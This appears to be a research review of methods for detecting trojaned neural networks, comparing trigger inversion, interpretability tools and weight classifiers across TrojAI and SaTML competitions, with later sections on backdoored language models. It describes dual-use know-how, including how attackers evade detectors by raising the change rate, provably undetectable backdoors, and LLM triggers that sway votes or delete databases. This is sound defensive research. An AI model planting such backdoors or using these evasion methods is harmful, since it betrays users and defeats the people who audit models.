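TABOR is the only one of the nine methods designed to detect trojans. It is Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the shape and effect of the trigger. Casper and colleagues first reproduced its published results on triggers of a few pixels, then tuned it for the ImageNet trojans. They found no compelling evidence that its pictures helped people identify the triggers.

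TABOR might still detect the trojans. An inversion program classifies a network as trojaned or clean using measurements such as the size of the recovered trigger and how often it works. The result doesn't depend on whether the trigger looks like a neat yellow square or coloured speckle.

The search is also unlikely to produce a neat square, because many different pixel patterns can push the network toward the same output and a gradient search stops at whichever one it reaches first. For example, Neural Cleanse recovered triggers for two face recognisers that worked well but looked nothing like the planted ones. Reese and colleagues add that even a recovered trigger with recognisable features may combine them in a way that nobody can make sense of.

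Three of the four methods that did best with people use an image generator or real photographs, which rules out most speckle. The resulting pictures are easier to recognise but may mislead. A patch can resemble a fork while the network is responding to some fine pattern in it, so someone still has to test the network on a picture with an actual fork pasted in. The restricted search could also miss a trigger that the generator can't draw. Detection doesn't require this trade-off, because the program only needs a pattern that works.

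Casper and colleagues' survey shows that a trigger-inversion method, TABOR, can do badly at helping people name a trigger. They did not measure whether it could tell this network from a clean one, so the survey doesn't show how it would have ranked at labelling networks as trojaned or clean.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes later attempts by other researchers to do better on the same network. (SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.) A team led by Jieun Yun beat the 49 per cent record with an improved version of the retrained generator. The runner-up was FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), from evaluators in the TrojAI programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

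FEUD starts with trigger inversion. It searches for a patch that causes the target class, with penalties that favour smooth, high-contrast patches and discourage any resemblance to the target class itself. This is a simple way to avoid results like the antlers that made clean networks see deer. A captioning step based on CLIP then describes the patch in words. Finally, a diffusion model, which is an image generator that can turn noise into a realistic picture, redraws the patch with the caption as a guide. Reese and colleagues give the results for each trojan:

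| Trigger | Kind | Affects | Attack success rate | People who chose the right trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | patch | any picture | 95.8% | 82% |
| Clownfish | patch | any picture | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star | patch | wallets | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | patch | red wolves | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar | style | any picture | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | style | any picture | 100% | 5% |
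| Jellybeans | style | piggy banks | 96.0% | 27% |
| Wood grain | style | ladles | 82.0% | 5% |
| Fork | object | any picture | 30.8% | 85% |
| Apple | object | any picture | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich | object | any picture | 37.2% | 88% |
| Donut | object | any picture | 42.8% | 76% |

The average is 45 per cent, so even the second-best entry fell short of the 2023 record. People recognised the objects 63 per cent of the time and the patches 59 per cent, but the four styles averaged only 12.5 per cent, the same as guessing. Trojans that work more reliably were not easier to recognise. Although the fork works on fewer than a third of pictures, 85 per cent of people identified it, while only 5 per cent identified elephant skin, which works every time.

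The 3 per cent score for the apple is well below chance, so FEUD's pictures must have steered people toward a wrong answer. FEUD's caption for the apple mentioned "a blue and green object". When a diffusion model makes a vague patch look more realistic, it can also make it look like the wrong thing.

The network also contained four trojans that the organisers had kept secret. Competitors knew the target classes and could use any means to guess the triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This was a better test of naming a trigger because competitors had no options to choose from. Two of the five entries got all four triggers, two got three, and one, which used SNAFUE, got only the spoon. Four of the five entries found the chair trojan, even though it works on only 17.6 per cent of pictures.

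Both entries that found all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, measures how sensitive a class is to each concept in a long list. It converts the concept's name into a direction in the network's activations and calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the class's score. It then ranks the concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network. Without this comparison, many concepts that normally belong to the class would be at the top of the list. Yun's team used a clean network to identify classes that the trojaned network had started to confuse. The linear weight classifier also gained accuracy from a comparison, by subtracting a public network's weights. A user who has only the suspect network can't make any of these comparisons.

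### Looking inside networks with known trojans

The Carnegie Mellon evaluators also tested whether interpretability tools could locate a trojan inside a language model. Reese and colleagues report training sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models from the contests, one clean and one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the twelve layers. Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as quantity, relative time or music.

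To look for a trojan feature, the team collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing the similarly common word "talkative", and random passages. They recorded which features were active on neutral words in these passages, such as a year or a city name. If the autoencoder had learned a trojan feature, "playfully" should change the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not.

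In several layers, the active features differed more in the trojaned model, but this also happened when the team compared the two kinds of harmless passage. The difference therefore had nothing to do with the trigger, and the team could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the trojan. They tested only one trojaned model and one trigger word. They also examined only neutral words, so they would have missed a feature that is active only on "playfully" itself.

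A second experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The team took 40 of the language models built for the April 2024 round. For each trojan, they gathered inputs that set it off and inputs that did not, and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The probe is the difference between the two averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}}$$

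To test a new input, the user multiplies its activations by $w$, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. On held-out inputs, the probe from the best layer had an average AUC of 0.935 across trojans and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose the best layer using those same held-out inputs.

To check whether the probe was just detecting the trigger's words, the team added the last word of the trigger to the inactive inputs. Probes on the model's initial word vectors then did no better than guessing, but probes on the best layers scored as well as before. For almost all the trojans, accuracy stopped improving after about the fourth of the 32 layers, so the model seems to encode early on that the trojan is active. Scores depended most on how the builders had planted the trojan. The average AUC was 0.998 when the target text always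 came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the answer.

These AUCs are similar to the best contest scores, but they measure how well a probe recognises inputs that set off a trojan. Training a probe requires examples that contain the trigger, so a probe could protect a model against a known trigger but can't show that an unfamiliar model has a trojan.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* uses nearly the same calculation, but also tests whether the direction controls the trojan. The researchers took pairs of pictures that differed only in the trigger and averaged the change in activations at each layer to get the direction. In 33 networks whose trojans worked reliably, they added this direction to the activations of clean pictures. The networks classified 94 per cent of these pictures as the target class, compared with 98 per cent of pictures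 with the trigger. Subtracting the direction from the activations of triggered pictures restored the correct label for 54 per cent.

They also removed the direction from the weights. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix $W$ that writes to the network's main stream of activations becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

For example, if $\hat r$ lies along the first coordinate, a layer that used to write (3, 2) now writes (0, 2). Removing the direction reduced the average attack success rate from 98 to 7 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than one percentage point. It failed only for one attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a faint pattern into the whole picture. Unlike a probe, which shows only that the activations contain information about the trojan, these changes show that the trojan depends on the direction.

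The same direction helps explain how trojans interact with adversarial examples. The researchers started with triggered CIFAR-100 pictures and searched for tiny changes that would alter the network's classification. For roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the pictures, the classification returned to the original, correct class. The resulting change in activations pointed largely against the trojan's direction, in effect switching the trojan off.

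All of this requires the trigger, because the researchers computed the direction from triggered pictures. They acknowledge that a defender would first have to reconstruct the trigger. The exception is their weight test on the early layers, which needs neither the trigger nor clean pictures and takes about a minute per network, but it misses patches, the triggers that inversion handles best.

### When a program reads the measurements

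Interpretability measurements are much better at labelling networks when a trained classifier uses them as input. The clearest case is SRI's work on game-playing agents. In one TrojAI game, an agent must avoid lava. If raising the input for "lava ahead" by 0.1 lowers the agent's score for moving forward by 0.3, the derivative of the score with respect to that input is −3. The negative value means that lava discourages the agent from moving forward. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the clean agent has such negative values and the trojaned agent has none, even though the trigger is absent.

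A person could see this difference on a coloured map of the game. SRI instead gave the derivatives to a neural network trained on labelled agents. For a set of ordinary game states, the network receives the derivatives of the action scores and of the agent's estimate of future reward, along with a measure of how undecided the agent is. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the first lava game and scored 0.98 without tuning on a second contest with randomised environments.

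The ICSI and linear weight classifiers did about as well on the first contest and scored 0.95 and 0.89 on the second. SRI reported its own figures, so small differences don't mean much. But feature attribution gave a detector enough information to match the best ones here, even though it mostly failed to highlight a visible patch in Casper and colleagues' test.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) applies a related idea to other networks. It argues that attributions on a few clean samples are a better basis for detection than sensitivity to adversarial changes, because a developer can reduce that sensitivity through training.

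Detectors can also measure attention in language models. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which determines how much every word draws on the others. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) reports that in trojaned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, the trigger captures the attention of some heads regardless of the rest of the sentence. AttenTD, the detector built on this finding, first searches for characters, words or phrases that change the model's answers when added to clean sentences. It then adds these candidates one at a time and measures attention. It labels the model trojaned if any candidate both changes enough answers and captures attention in this way, as *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

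AttenTD searches for a trigger and then applies a fixed rule based on attention, without using a classifier trained on labelled models. The rule serves the same purpose as Ex-Ray's comparison of neurons. Some words can change a clean model's answer by accident, and the rule should dismiss those that do so without capturing attention. An attacker who knows the rule may be able to avoid it.

Reese and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2, a much larger model with 9 billion parameters. They compared a clean version with two trojaned ones, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. They used only five prompts per trigger and knew the triggers in advance, so the result supports the explanation behind AttenTD but doesn't test AttenTD as a detector.

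*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) examines which neurons are active together. The method links two neurons when their activations are strongly correlated, then gradually accepts weaker correlations. Chains of links sometimes close into loops, and some loops persist over a wide range of correlations before other links fill them in. In a trojaned ResNet-18, the most persistent loop included a direct link between an early layer and a late one. The researchers interpret this link as a shortcut created by the trojan. Reese and colleagues say the loops differed reliably between clean and trojaned networks and led to a highly competitive detector. They describe the loops as a pattern in activations on triggered inputs, so a defender without such inputs would need candidate triggers or some other substitute.

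### Has anyone compared them on the same task?

These studies only partly compare interpretability tools with trojan detectors. Casper and colleagues' survey tested one trigger-inversion method, TABOR, alongside interpretability tools, but the task was to name the triggers in a single network. SRI's classifier competed with other detectors at labelling agents as clean or trojaned, but nobody had to read its attributions. None of these studies asked people to use an interpretability tool to label each network in a mix of clean and trojaned ones, so they provide no AUC for such a tool to compare with a detector's.

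The closest comparison is *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023), which uses feature visualisation, one of the techniques in Casper and colleagues' survey, as the input to a detector. For every class, *TRIGS* creates one picture that raises the class's score as far as possible and one that lowers it, with penalties that keep the pictures smooth. Hussein and colleagues expect a trigger to leave traces even in the pictures for classes other than its target. For instance, if a yellow square makes the network classify an image as a speed limit sign, adding that square may be the easiest way to lower the score for "yield sign".

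A network with 1,000 classes gives 2,000 pictures, too many for a classifier to use directly. TRIGS therefore replaces them with eleven statistics for each pixel position, such as the minimum, maximum and average. It calculates these across all the pictures and again for each of the two kinds. A classifier trained on labelled networks then uses the statistics to classify the network as trojaned or clean. Hussein and colleagues report that TRIGS matched or beat the best existing detectors on two public collections of convolutional networks, and that it beat the comparison methods by a large margin on a new collection of vision transformers.

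Feature visualisation can supply enough information to label a network as trojaned or clean, even though two of the four versions in Casper and colleagues' survey were among the worst at helping people name a trigger. But Hussein and colleagues' classifier learned from labelled networks, and its inputs were statistics that no longer form a recognisable picture. Their method doesn't have a person look at the original pictures, so their results don't show whether someone could have found the same traces by eye.

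## Why do the detectors do better, and when does the advantage disappear?

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) report in *Gradient Shaping* that trigger inversion won nine of eleven TrojAI rounds and weight analysis won the other two. Most of the winners belonged to research teams in the programme. The rules excluded any tool whose output a person has to read, so these wins don't show that interpretability tools would have lost.

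Five factors could explain the detectors' scores. The search used in trigger inversion may suit the triggers that attackers use, and gradients may lead to those triggers easily. Meta-classifiers learn from labelled networks. A trojan may leave clearer traces in a network with little spare capacity. Finally, the contests only require detectors to classify each network as trojaned or clean. Cases where one of these factors is missing show how much it matters.

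### The search suits the usual trigger

Trigger inversion usually searches for a small change that works on every picture, and many planted trojans have that kind of trigger. This makes the search much narrower, because it doesn't have to cover most of what the network has learned. In contrast, a feature visualisation of "speed limit sign" shows whatever activates that class, and the trigger may be only a small part of it.

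Attackers often have practical reasons to use patches. Reese and colleagues point out that object detectors are mostly used on physical scenes, where someone can stick a patch on an object but can't restyle everything in view.

Detection gets worse when the trigger is not the kind the search was designed to find. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, triggers that work on only some source classes defeat most countermeasures, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, and a transparent pattern over the whole image defeats many. Developers can redesign the search for other triggers, as they did for photo filters, warps and triggers split between an image and a question. These searches found triggers that a patch search would miss, but the defender still has to guess roughly what kind of trigger the attacker used.

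Interpretability tools don't work better on the trojans that trigger inversion handles poorly. None of the nine methods in Casper and colleagues' survey helped people name the style triggers. With FEUD, people recognised the two patches that work on any picture much more often than the two that work on only one source class. Four patches are too few to establish a pattern, and FEUD begins with an inversion search, so it may share inversion's weakness.

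A trigger can also fit every assumption and still escape. Suppose a network has only two classes, and Neural Cleanse finds masks of size 20 and 100. The median is 60, and both masks are 40 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is 40 as well. The index of the smaller mask is then

$$\frac{40}{1.4826 \times 40} \approx 0.67$$

The 40s cancel, so any two unequal masks give the same index, far below the threshold of 2. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* proves this in general. Even if the search recovers the trigger perfectly, the outlier test has nothing to compare it with. In tasks with more classes, the test can compare it with the results for the clean classes. Neural Cleanse needs no labelled networks partly because it gets its clean examples from the network it is testing.

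### Gradients lead to the usual trigger

Trigger inversion relies on gradients to lead it to a small universal trigger. Zhu and colleagues explain why they usually do in terms of the change rate, which is how sharply the network's output changes when an input carrying the trigger is slightly altered. This rate is low for ordinary trojans. For example, if the trigger is a yellow square, the network still classifies the image as a speed limit sign when the square is a slightly different shade or has some noise on it. They found that trojans often tolerate more noise than the network's normal task does, and they attribute this to the simplicity of most triggers.

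A search for such a trigger only has to come close. Suppose the trigger has one adjustable number, and gradients lead to the right answer from 30 per cent of the possible starting values. Two random starts then give a better than even chance of finding it. If only 2 per cent of starting values work, the program needs about 35 starts for the same chance. A narrow region of working values also requires small steps, since a large one can jump over it, and small steps make each search slower.

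Zhu and colleagues prove two versions of this. For a piecewise linear function of one variable, the chance of reaching the trigger from a random start increases with the width of the region around it. For functions of many variables, the search converges faster when the output changes less steeply near the trigger. The second result assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which roughly means that the function is steep wherever its value is far above its minimum. This rules out misleading local minima, such as the wing-shaped pattern on which Neural Cleanse sometimes settled, so the theorem does not cover one of the main difficulties of real searches.

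They also tested the idea on ten published attacks, training ten trojaned and ten clean CIFAR-10 networks for each. They measured each trigger's effective radius, the smallest change to the trigger that stops it from working, averaged over many pictures. A low change rate gives a large radius. Neural Cleanse detected attacks with larger radii more easily, and the radius accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in AUC. This is only moderate evidence, because the sample was small and the attacks differed in other ways. WaNet, for example, warps the whole picture, so a program that looks for a patch would have trouble detecting it whatever its radius.

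Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They show that an attacker can deliberately raise the change rate without weakening the trojan, and that the main inversion programs then fail. (The paper's abstract and Reese and colleagues both say the attack reduces the change rate, but the rate rises in the paper's proofs and experiments.) The 2022 competition is also consistent with this explanation. Its trojans were hard to activate with triggers that only approximated the real ones, and Neural Cleanse scored only 0.737.

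The change rate is a better explanation of why inversion works than of why it beats interpretability tools. Feature synthesis also follows gradients, so it too should find a trigger more easily when the trigger has a large radius. But the two methods use the result differently, and a pattern close enough to the trigger to set off a trojan may not be close enough for a person to recognise.

### How far a trojan departs from the normal task

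Detectors that use weights or answers don't search for a trigger, so the change rate can't explain their results directly. A more general theorem from the Indiana University team, which Reese and colleagues present, concerns the distance between the task a clean network learns and the task a trojaned one learns.

Each task is like a box of labelled pictures. The normal box holds ordinary traffic signs with correct labels. The trojaned box holds the same pictures plus some triggered signs with the attacker's label. Any set of labelled pictures makes up some share of each box, and the distance between the tasks, called the total variation distance, is the largest difference between those two shares for any set. If every sign also appears once with a yellow square, half of the pictures in the trojaned box never appear in the normal one, so the distance is 0.5. If only stop signs appear with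 the square, and they make up 5 per cent of ordinary pictures, then 5 of every 105 pictures in the trojaned box are triggered and the distance is just under 0.05.

The theorem gives an upper and a lower bound on this distance using four quantities:

- the share of inputs on which the trigger works
- how much more often triggered inputs occur in the trojaned task than their originals do in the normal one
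- how rare triggered inputs are in normal data
- how much the trojaned model's answers to them differ from normal answers

The example shows why a trigger for one source class can be harder to detect than a universal one, even for a method that doesn't look for triggers. If near misses also set off a trojan, it affects more inputs, so the distance should be larger for triggers with a low change rate. A trojaned network may also answer differently on some inputs without a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these side-effect inputs, and a classifier such as MNTD would need them if it worked on ordinary queries.

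The theorem only bounds the distance. Reese and colleagues assume that a smaller distance makes a trojan harder to detect. The distance also measures behaviour rather than weights, and two networks that behave identically can have different weights. So the theorem is a reason to expect some trojans to be harder to detect than others, but it can't be used to predict the score of a particular weight classifier.

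### Meta-classifiers learn from labelled networks

A meta-classifier learns from many labelled networks, which a person using an interpretability tool seldom has. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports that the linear classifier generally needs about 50 training networks, although a few are enough for some designs.

Round 9 of TrojAI had 210 training networks that processed text, but they covered three tasks and three designs. The developers needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations, which left only about 23 networks for each. Some classifiers still worked, but many did poorly. To find out whether the shortage was to blame, the developers added networks from the test set, which NIST had since released and was three times as large as the training set. Every classifier then scored at least 0.6 on the holdout set, with an average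 of 0.77.

That average is still low. The same method scored 0.99 on image classification, so the shortage can't have been the only problem in round 9. Purdue's trigger-inversion detector scored 0.92 on that round's test set. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods were tested on different hidden networks, but inversion depended less on a large supply of labelled examples.

The reference networks also have to resemble the network under test. The developers examined this with 400 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Half of the trojaned networks had a checkerboard as their trigger and the other half had a watermark. The developers trained the classifier on clean networks and one kind of trojan, then tested it on other clean networks and the other kind:

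| Network design | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the classifier worked well on a trigger that wasn't in its training data. The unsorted version mostly did no better than guessing, but the new trigger probably isn't the reason. All these networks started from random weights, and the unsorted version did badly on them even when the trigger stayed the same.

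This is good evidence that a weight classifier can learn something more general than one trigger. But the same people trained all 400 networks on the same data. If their way of planting trojans had a side effect on the weights, the classifier could have used it to detect both triggers. A buyer's network may come from someone who uses a different method, and it may not have that side effect.

Interpretability tools also benefit from reference networks, as SRI's classifier of attributions and the best entries in the 2024 competition did. So part of the gap between the two families comes from the examples they receive rather than from how they examine a network.

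### Round 13, when the references stopped helping

Round 13, in February 2023, was the hardest test of meta-classifiers on pictures. The networks were object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes 128 training networks and 192 test networks in three designs. Some were trained to find invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes from real photographs or a video game, and others were trained on aerial photographs. A trigger could change an object's label, delete its box, move the box or add a new one. Some triggers worked only in the right colour, texture, shape or position.

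*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* says that the training and test networks had different distributions and triggers. NIST's description doesn't mention this, so the claim rests on that paper. The scores for round 13, and for the earlier object-detection round where available, were:

| Detector | Round 10 AUC | Round 13 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weight classifier | 0.96 | 0.52 |
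| ICSI weight statistics | – | 0.75 |
| SRI classifier of weight gradients | – | 0.51 |
| SRI classifier of mistakes on triggered inputs | – | 0.76 |
| ODSCAN (trigger inversion) | 0.951 | 0.926 |

All seven versions of the linear classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The standard version had a cross-entropy of 1.14, much worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always predicting a 50 per cent chance of a trojan. It made confident predictions based on a difference it had learned between clean and trojaned networks, but that difference didn't hold in the test set.

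SRI's gradient classifier, which had reached 0.90 on image classifiers, also failed. Reese and colleagues suggest that its candidate triggers may not have set off the trojans, or that the triggers were too varied to change the weights in a consistent way. SRI did better by counting, for each pair of classes, how often the model classified objects of one class as the other when they carried a candidate trigger.

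ODSCAN, the winner, is a Purdue method that adapts trigger inversion to object detectors. The main difficulty is the number of possible searches. With 20 classes, there are 380 pairs of a source and a target class. An object detector also evaluates many possible boxes in each picture, most of which it never displays, and the trojan may affect any of them.

ODSCAN first uses a few clean images to choose the source and target classes most likely to be involved in an attack. It then places a candidate trigger near an object of the source class and adjusts the trigger for a few steps, trying to turn every possible box into the target class at once. It keeps only the boxes whose confidence scores for that class have risen most, and repeats this selection as the search continues. This cuts scanning time to a few hundred seconds per network, within the ten-minute limit.

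It also restricts the trigger to a polygon whose corners the search can move. A search that can change any pixel may produce speckle spread across the picture and miss a trojan that responds only to a particular shape. Feature synthesis tools that draw with an image generator have a similar restriction, but here it is meant to help the search rather than a human reader.

Finally, ODSCAN has to determine whether somebody planted the trigger it found. The success rate alone is a poor guide, because patches can succeed more than half the time on clean object detectors, and the triggers that ODSCAN recovers for real trojans often succeed only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks the network's confidence in individual boxes. In the Purdue team's tests on 594 networks from the two object-detection rounds, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with an average of 0.61 for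 six scanners adapted from image classification.

Between rounds 10 and 13, the linear classifier fell from near the top to chance level, while ODSCAN lost less than three points. This suggests that labelled reference networks account for a large part of a weight classifier's advantage and a much smaller part of trigger inversion's. The number of reference networks doesn't explain the classifier's drop, because it scored 0.97 in the question-answering round with about 40 per design, and round 13 had about 43.

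The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the changed triggers, because Round 13 also introduced several kinds of picture at once and its networks had more spare capacity. ODSCAN had an advantage because its developers built it for this kind of model and expected patches. The adapted scanners also inverted triggers but did badly, so trigger inversion alone was not enough.

### Did the contest detectors overfit?

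NIST ran two more tests to find out how much the detectors had learned about trojans in general and how much about one contest. In the first, it took detectors from the image-classification rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the networks from the other two rounds.

Most detectors did worse on rounds other than their own. The good August detectors from SRI and from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers did well on their own round, but kept only a little of that performance on the December networks and did poorly or only slightly better than that on the February ones. A December detector from a team that included the University of California, San Diego, did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. Some of the Purdue and Rutgers team's February detectors also did well on the August round and reasonably well on the December one, which Reese and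 colleagues see as progress towards more general detectors. SRI's February detectors did not transfer well.

Poor transfer isn't limited to weight classifiers, since SRI and Purdue both relied heavily on trigger inversion in these rounds. But NIST measured the results by cross-entropy, so a detector could rank the networks from another round fairly well and still score badly because its probabilities were wrong. The test may therefore overstate how much ability was lost.

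The second test compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout networks of the February round. If a team had memorised the training networks, its detector would do much better on those than on the other two sets. If the team had used repeated submissions to learn about the hidden test set, its detector would do better on the test networks than on the holdout ones.

NIST found that some detectors overfit the training networks. Three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training networks and badly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round. SRI's last submission shows the same trade-off. In the cases NIST examined, test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores, so tuning against the leaderboard doesn't seem to explain the winners'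 results there.

The February round was one contest on one kind of task. Its leaderboard scores indicate how well detectors perform on new networks from the same builders, but the results across rounds are a better guide to how they would perform on a network from somewhere else.

### A trojan needs room in the network

A trojaned network has to use the same weights for its normal task and the trojan. If the normal task already uses most of them, adding a trojan should change them noticeably. If the network is much larger than the task requires, training can spread the trojan over weights that would otherwise do little.

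Suppose a trojan has to add 10 to the target class's score, and each weight it changes receives a signal of 1. If it changes ten weights, each has to change by 1, but if it changes 10,000, each has to change by only 0.001, and no single weight would look unusual. A statistic that adds up the changes might still reveal the trojan, as the row sums of the last layer sometimes do, but it would be harder to detect with a classifier that picks out individual weights.

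Reese and colleagues report a trend in this direction. With the same data and type of trigger, the ICSI detector became less accurate as the networks grew. They warn against reading too much into this. Larger networks produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to find the useful ones, and a shortage of examples could explain the fall in accuracy even if the trojans were no better hidden. The networks also differed in design, and a trojan may be more visible in a ResNet than in a VGG network, whatever their sizes.

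The linear classifier shows a similar pattern in round 9, where it did better on question-answering networks that used Electra and DistilBERT than on those that used the more complex RoBERTa. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* takes this as support for the spare-capacity explanation. It suggests, but does not test, that developers could make trojans easier to find by using networks no larger than the task requires. The same classifier scored 0.98 on the vision transformers of round 11, so a modern design doesn't necessarily make a trojan hard to detect.

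NIST tried to examine capacity in round 13. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told competitors that the round's networks had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs used in round 10. The linear classifier collapsed, as the capacity explanation would predict. But NIST also wanted to test detectors on several kinds of picture, so it changed the capacity and the pictures together, and the triggers were new as well. A clean test would vary only the size of the layers and keep the data, the trigger, the design and the number of labelled networks fixed.

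*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* reports that this problem also affects Neural Cleanse, even though trigger inversion doesn't read the weights directly. The researchers trained a clean and a trojaned version of each of four large image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. The triggers were universal patches that covered 3.5 per cent of the picture and worked more than 99 per cent of the time, so they were well within Neural Cleanse's stated range.

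Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the trojaned network correctly in only one of the eight cases, the shallowest design on CIFAR-10. It flagged both networks in two cases and neither in the other five. The gap between the two networks' scores generally shrank as the networks got deeper. Depth seems to matter more here than the number of weights, since the deepest network had 33 million weights and the shallowest had 39 million. The researchers suspect that deeper networks use more abstract features, which are harder to trace back to a patch. Each case had only one trojaned network, so an unlucky starting point could account for some of the failures.

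It is unknown whether interpretability tools have the same problem. Casper and colleagues' benchmark tests them on twelve trojans in one ResNet-50, so it can't show how their performance changes with network size.

### The contests ask for one bit

Deciding whether a model is clean or trojaned takes one bit of information, choosing the right trigger from eight options takes three, and describing the trigger without any options takes more. A detector can classify models correctly using any difference between clean and trojaned models, even one unrelated to how the trigger works. For example, the random forest that used the sizes of weight tensors did better than chance, although its developers couldn't say why.

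The detectors' lead shrinks quickly when the task requires more than detection. In the 2022 competition, teams that could correctly label almost every network as trojaned or clean still couldn't outline the triggers reliably, and TABOR, an inversion method, did badly at helping people identify them.

Relying on people to interpret a tool's output is a separate obstacle. SRI's attribution classifier and TRIGS did well without human interpretation, but CLIP did worse than people in Casper and colleagues' survey, so a poor automated interpreter can also miss information in the output.

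Even deciding whether a network is trojaned can be hard outside a contest. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* reports that MNTD had a good AUC over many networks but could not reliably tell whether an individual network was trojaned. Most buyers have only one network to check. AUC measures how consistently trojaned networks score higher than clean ones, but it doesn't provide a threshold for classifying a single network. Slight changes to the settings of MNTD's meta-classifier also made the method fail even when judged by AUC.

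Trigger inversion has an advantage over weight classifiers that the contest scores don't measure. A weight classifier gives the model's buyer only a probability, but trigger inversion gives them a candidate trigger they can test by pasting it onto new images. If most of the images change class, that is evidence of a weakness, regardless of the detector's threshold.

### Limits in principle

All these results concern trojans that existing methods plant in existing networks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no detector can work against every trojan, given certain assumptions about the attacker and about what computers can do efficiently.

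The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers a defender who can only send inputs to a network and see its outputs. Whoever trains the network can add a trojan so that no efficient program will find an input on which the trojaned and original networks differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. A detector that relies on outputs, such as MNTD, therefore can't be guaranteed to work against every attacker.

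In the second theorem, the defender has all the weights and the training data. Again, no efficient program can tell the trojaned network from a clean one with better than negligible success. This result applies to networks much simpler than those in the contests, with one hidden layer whose weights are random and training that adjusts only the output. The proof also assumes that particular mathematical problems, one of them related to problems used in cryptography, have no efficient solution.

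These theorems don't favor any family of detectors. Trigger searches, weight classifiers and automated interpretability tools are all efficient programs, so the second theorem rules out success for all of them where it applies. The theorems are consistent with the contest scores because they show that a capable attacker who controls training can produce undetectable trojans, not that ordinary data poisoning does so.

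*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when defence is possible. An attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger input but the same answer almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether that input triggers a trojan. This is input-level detection, so it doesn't settle whether a defender could classify a network as trojaned or clean before seeing the input.

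If computing power is unlimited, whether defence works depends on how complicated the possible functions are. The measure of complexity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. Defence works if the attacker can change the answers on only a small enough share of inputs, and that share must be smaller when the functions are more complicated.

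When computing power is limited, an efficient defence exists for any kind of function that a program can efficiently learn from examples. For some kinds, such as decision trees of moderate size, defending is easier than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible, then no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, but it is not known whether the networks that training produces are simple enough to defend.

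The positive results also depend on a restriction that favours the defender. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly drawn trigger, whereas real attackers choose their own.

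## Does the same ranking hold for language models?

Most of the networks in the contests choose from a fixed list of answers. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker can train it to produce almost any text. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a model that normally declines to tell people how to vote but recommends a particular candidate when the question contains both the word "Asian" and a certain hashtag. Another example is a model that writes database commands and deletes the database when it reads a nonsense phrase.

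The type of trigger inversion that performed best in the image rounds works poorly on language models. The detectors that do better either search for the target instead of the trigger or take candidate triggers from text the model generates.

### Why text is harder to search

A gradient search works by changing a trigger gradually. It can make a pixel slightly more yellow, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Trying every phrase is also impractical. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) puts the vocabulary of a language model at up to about 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

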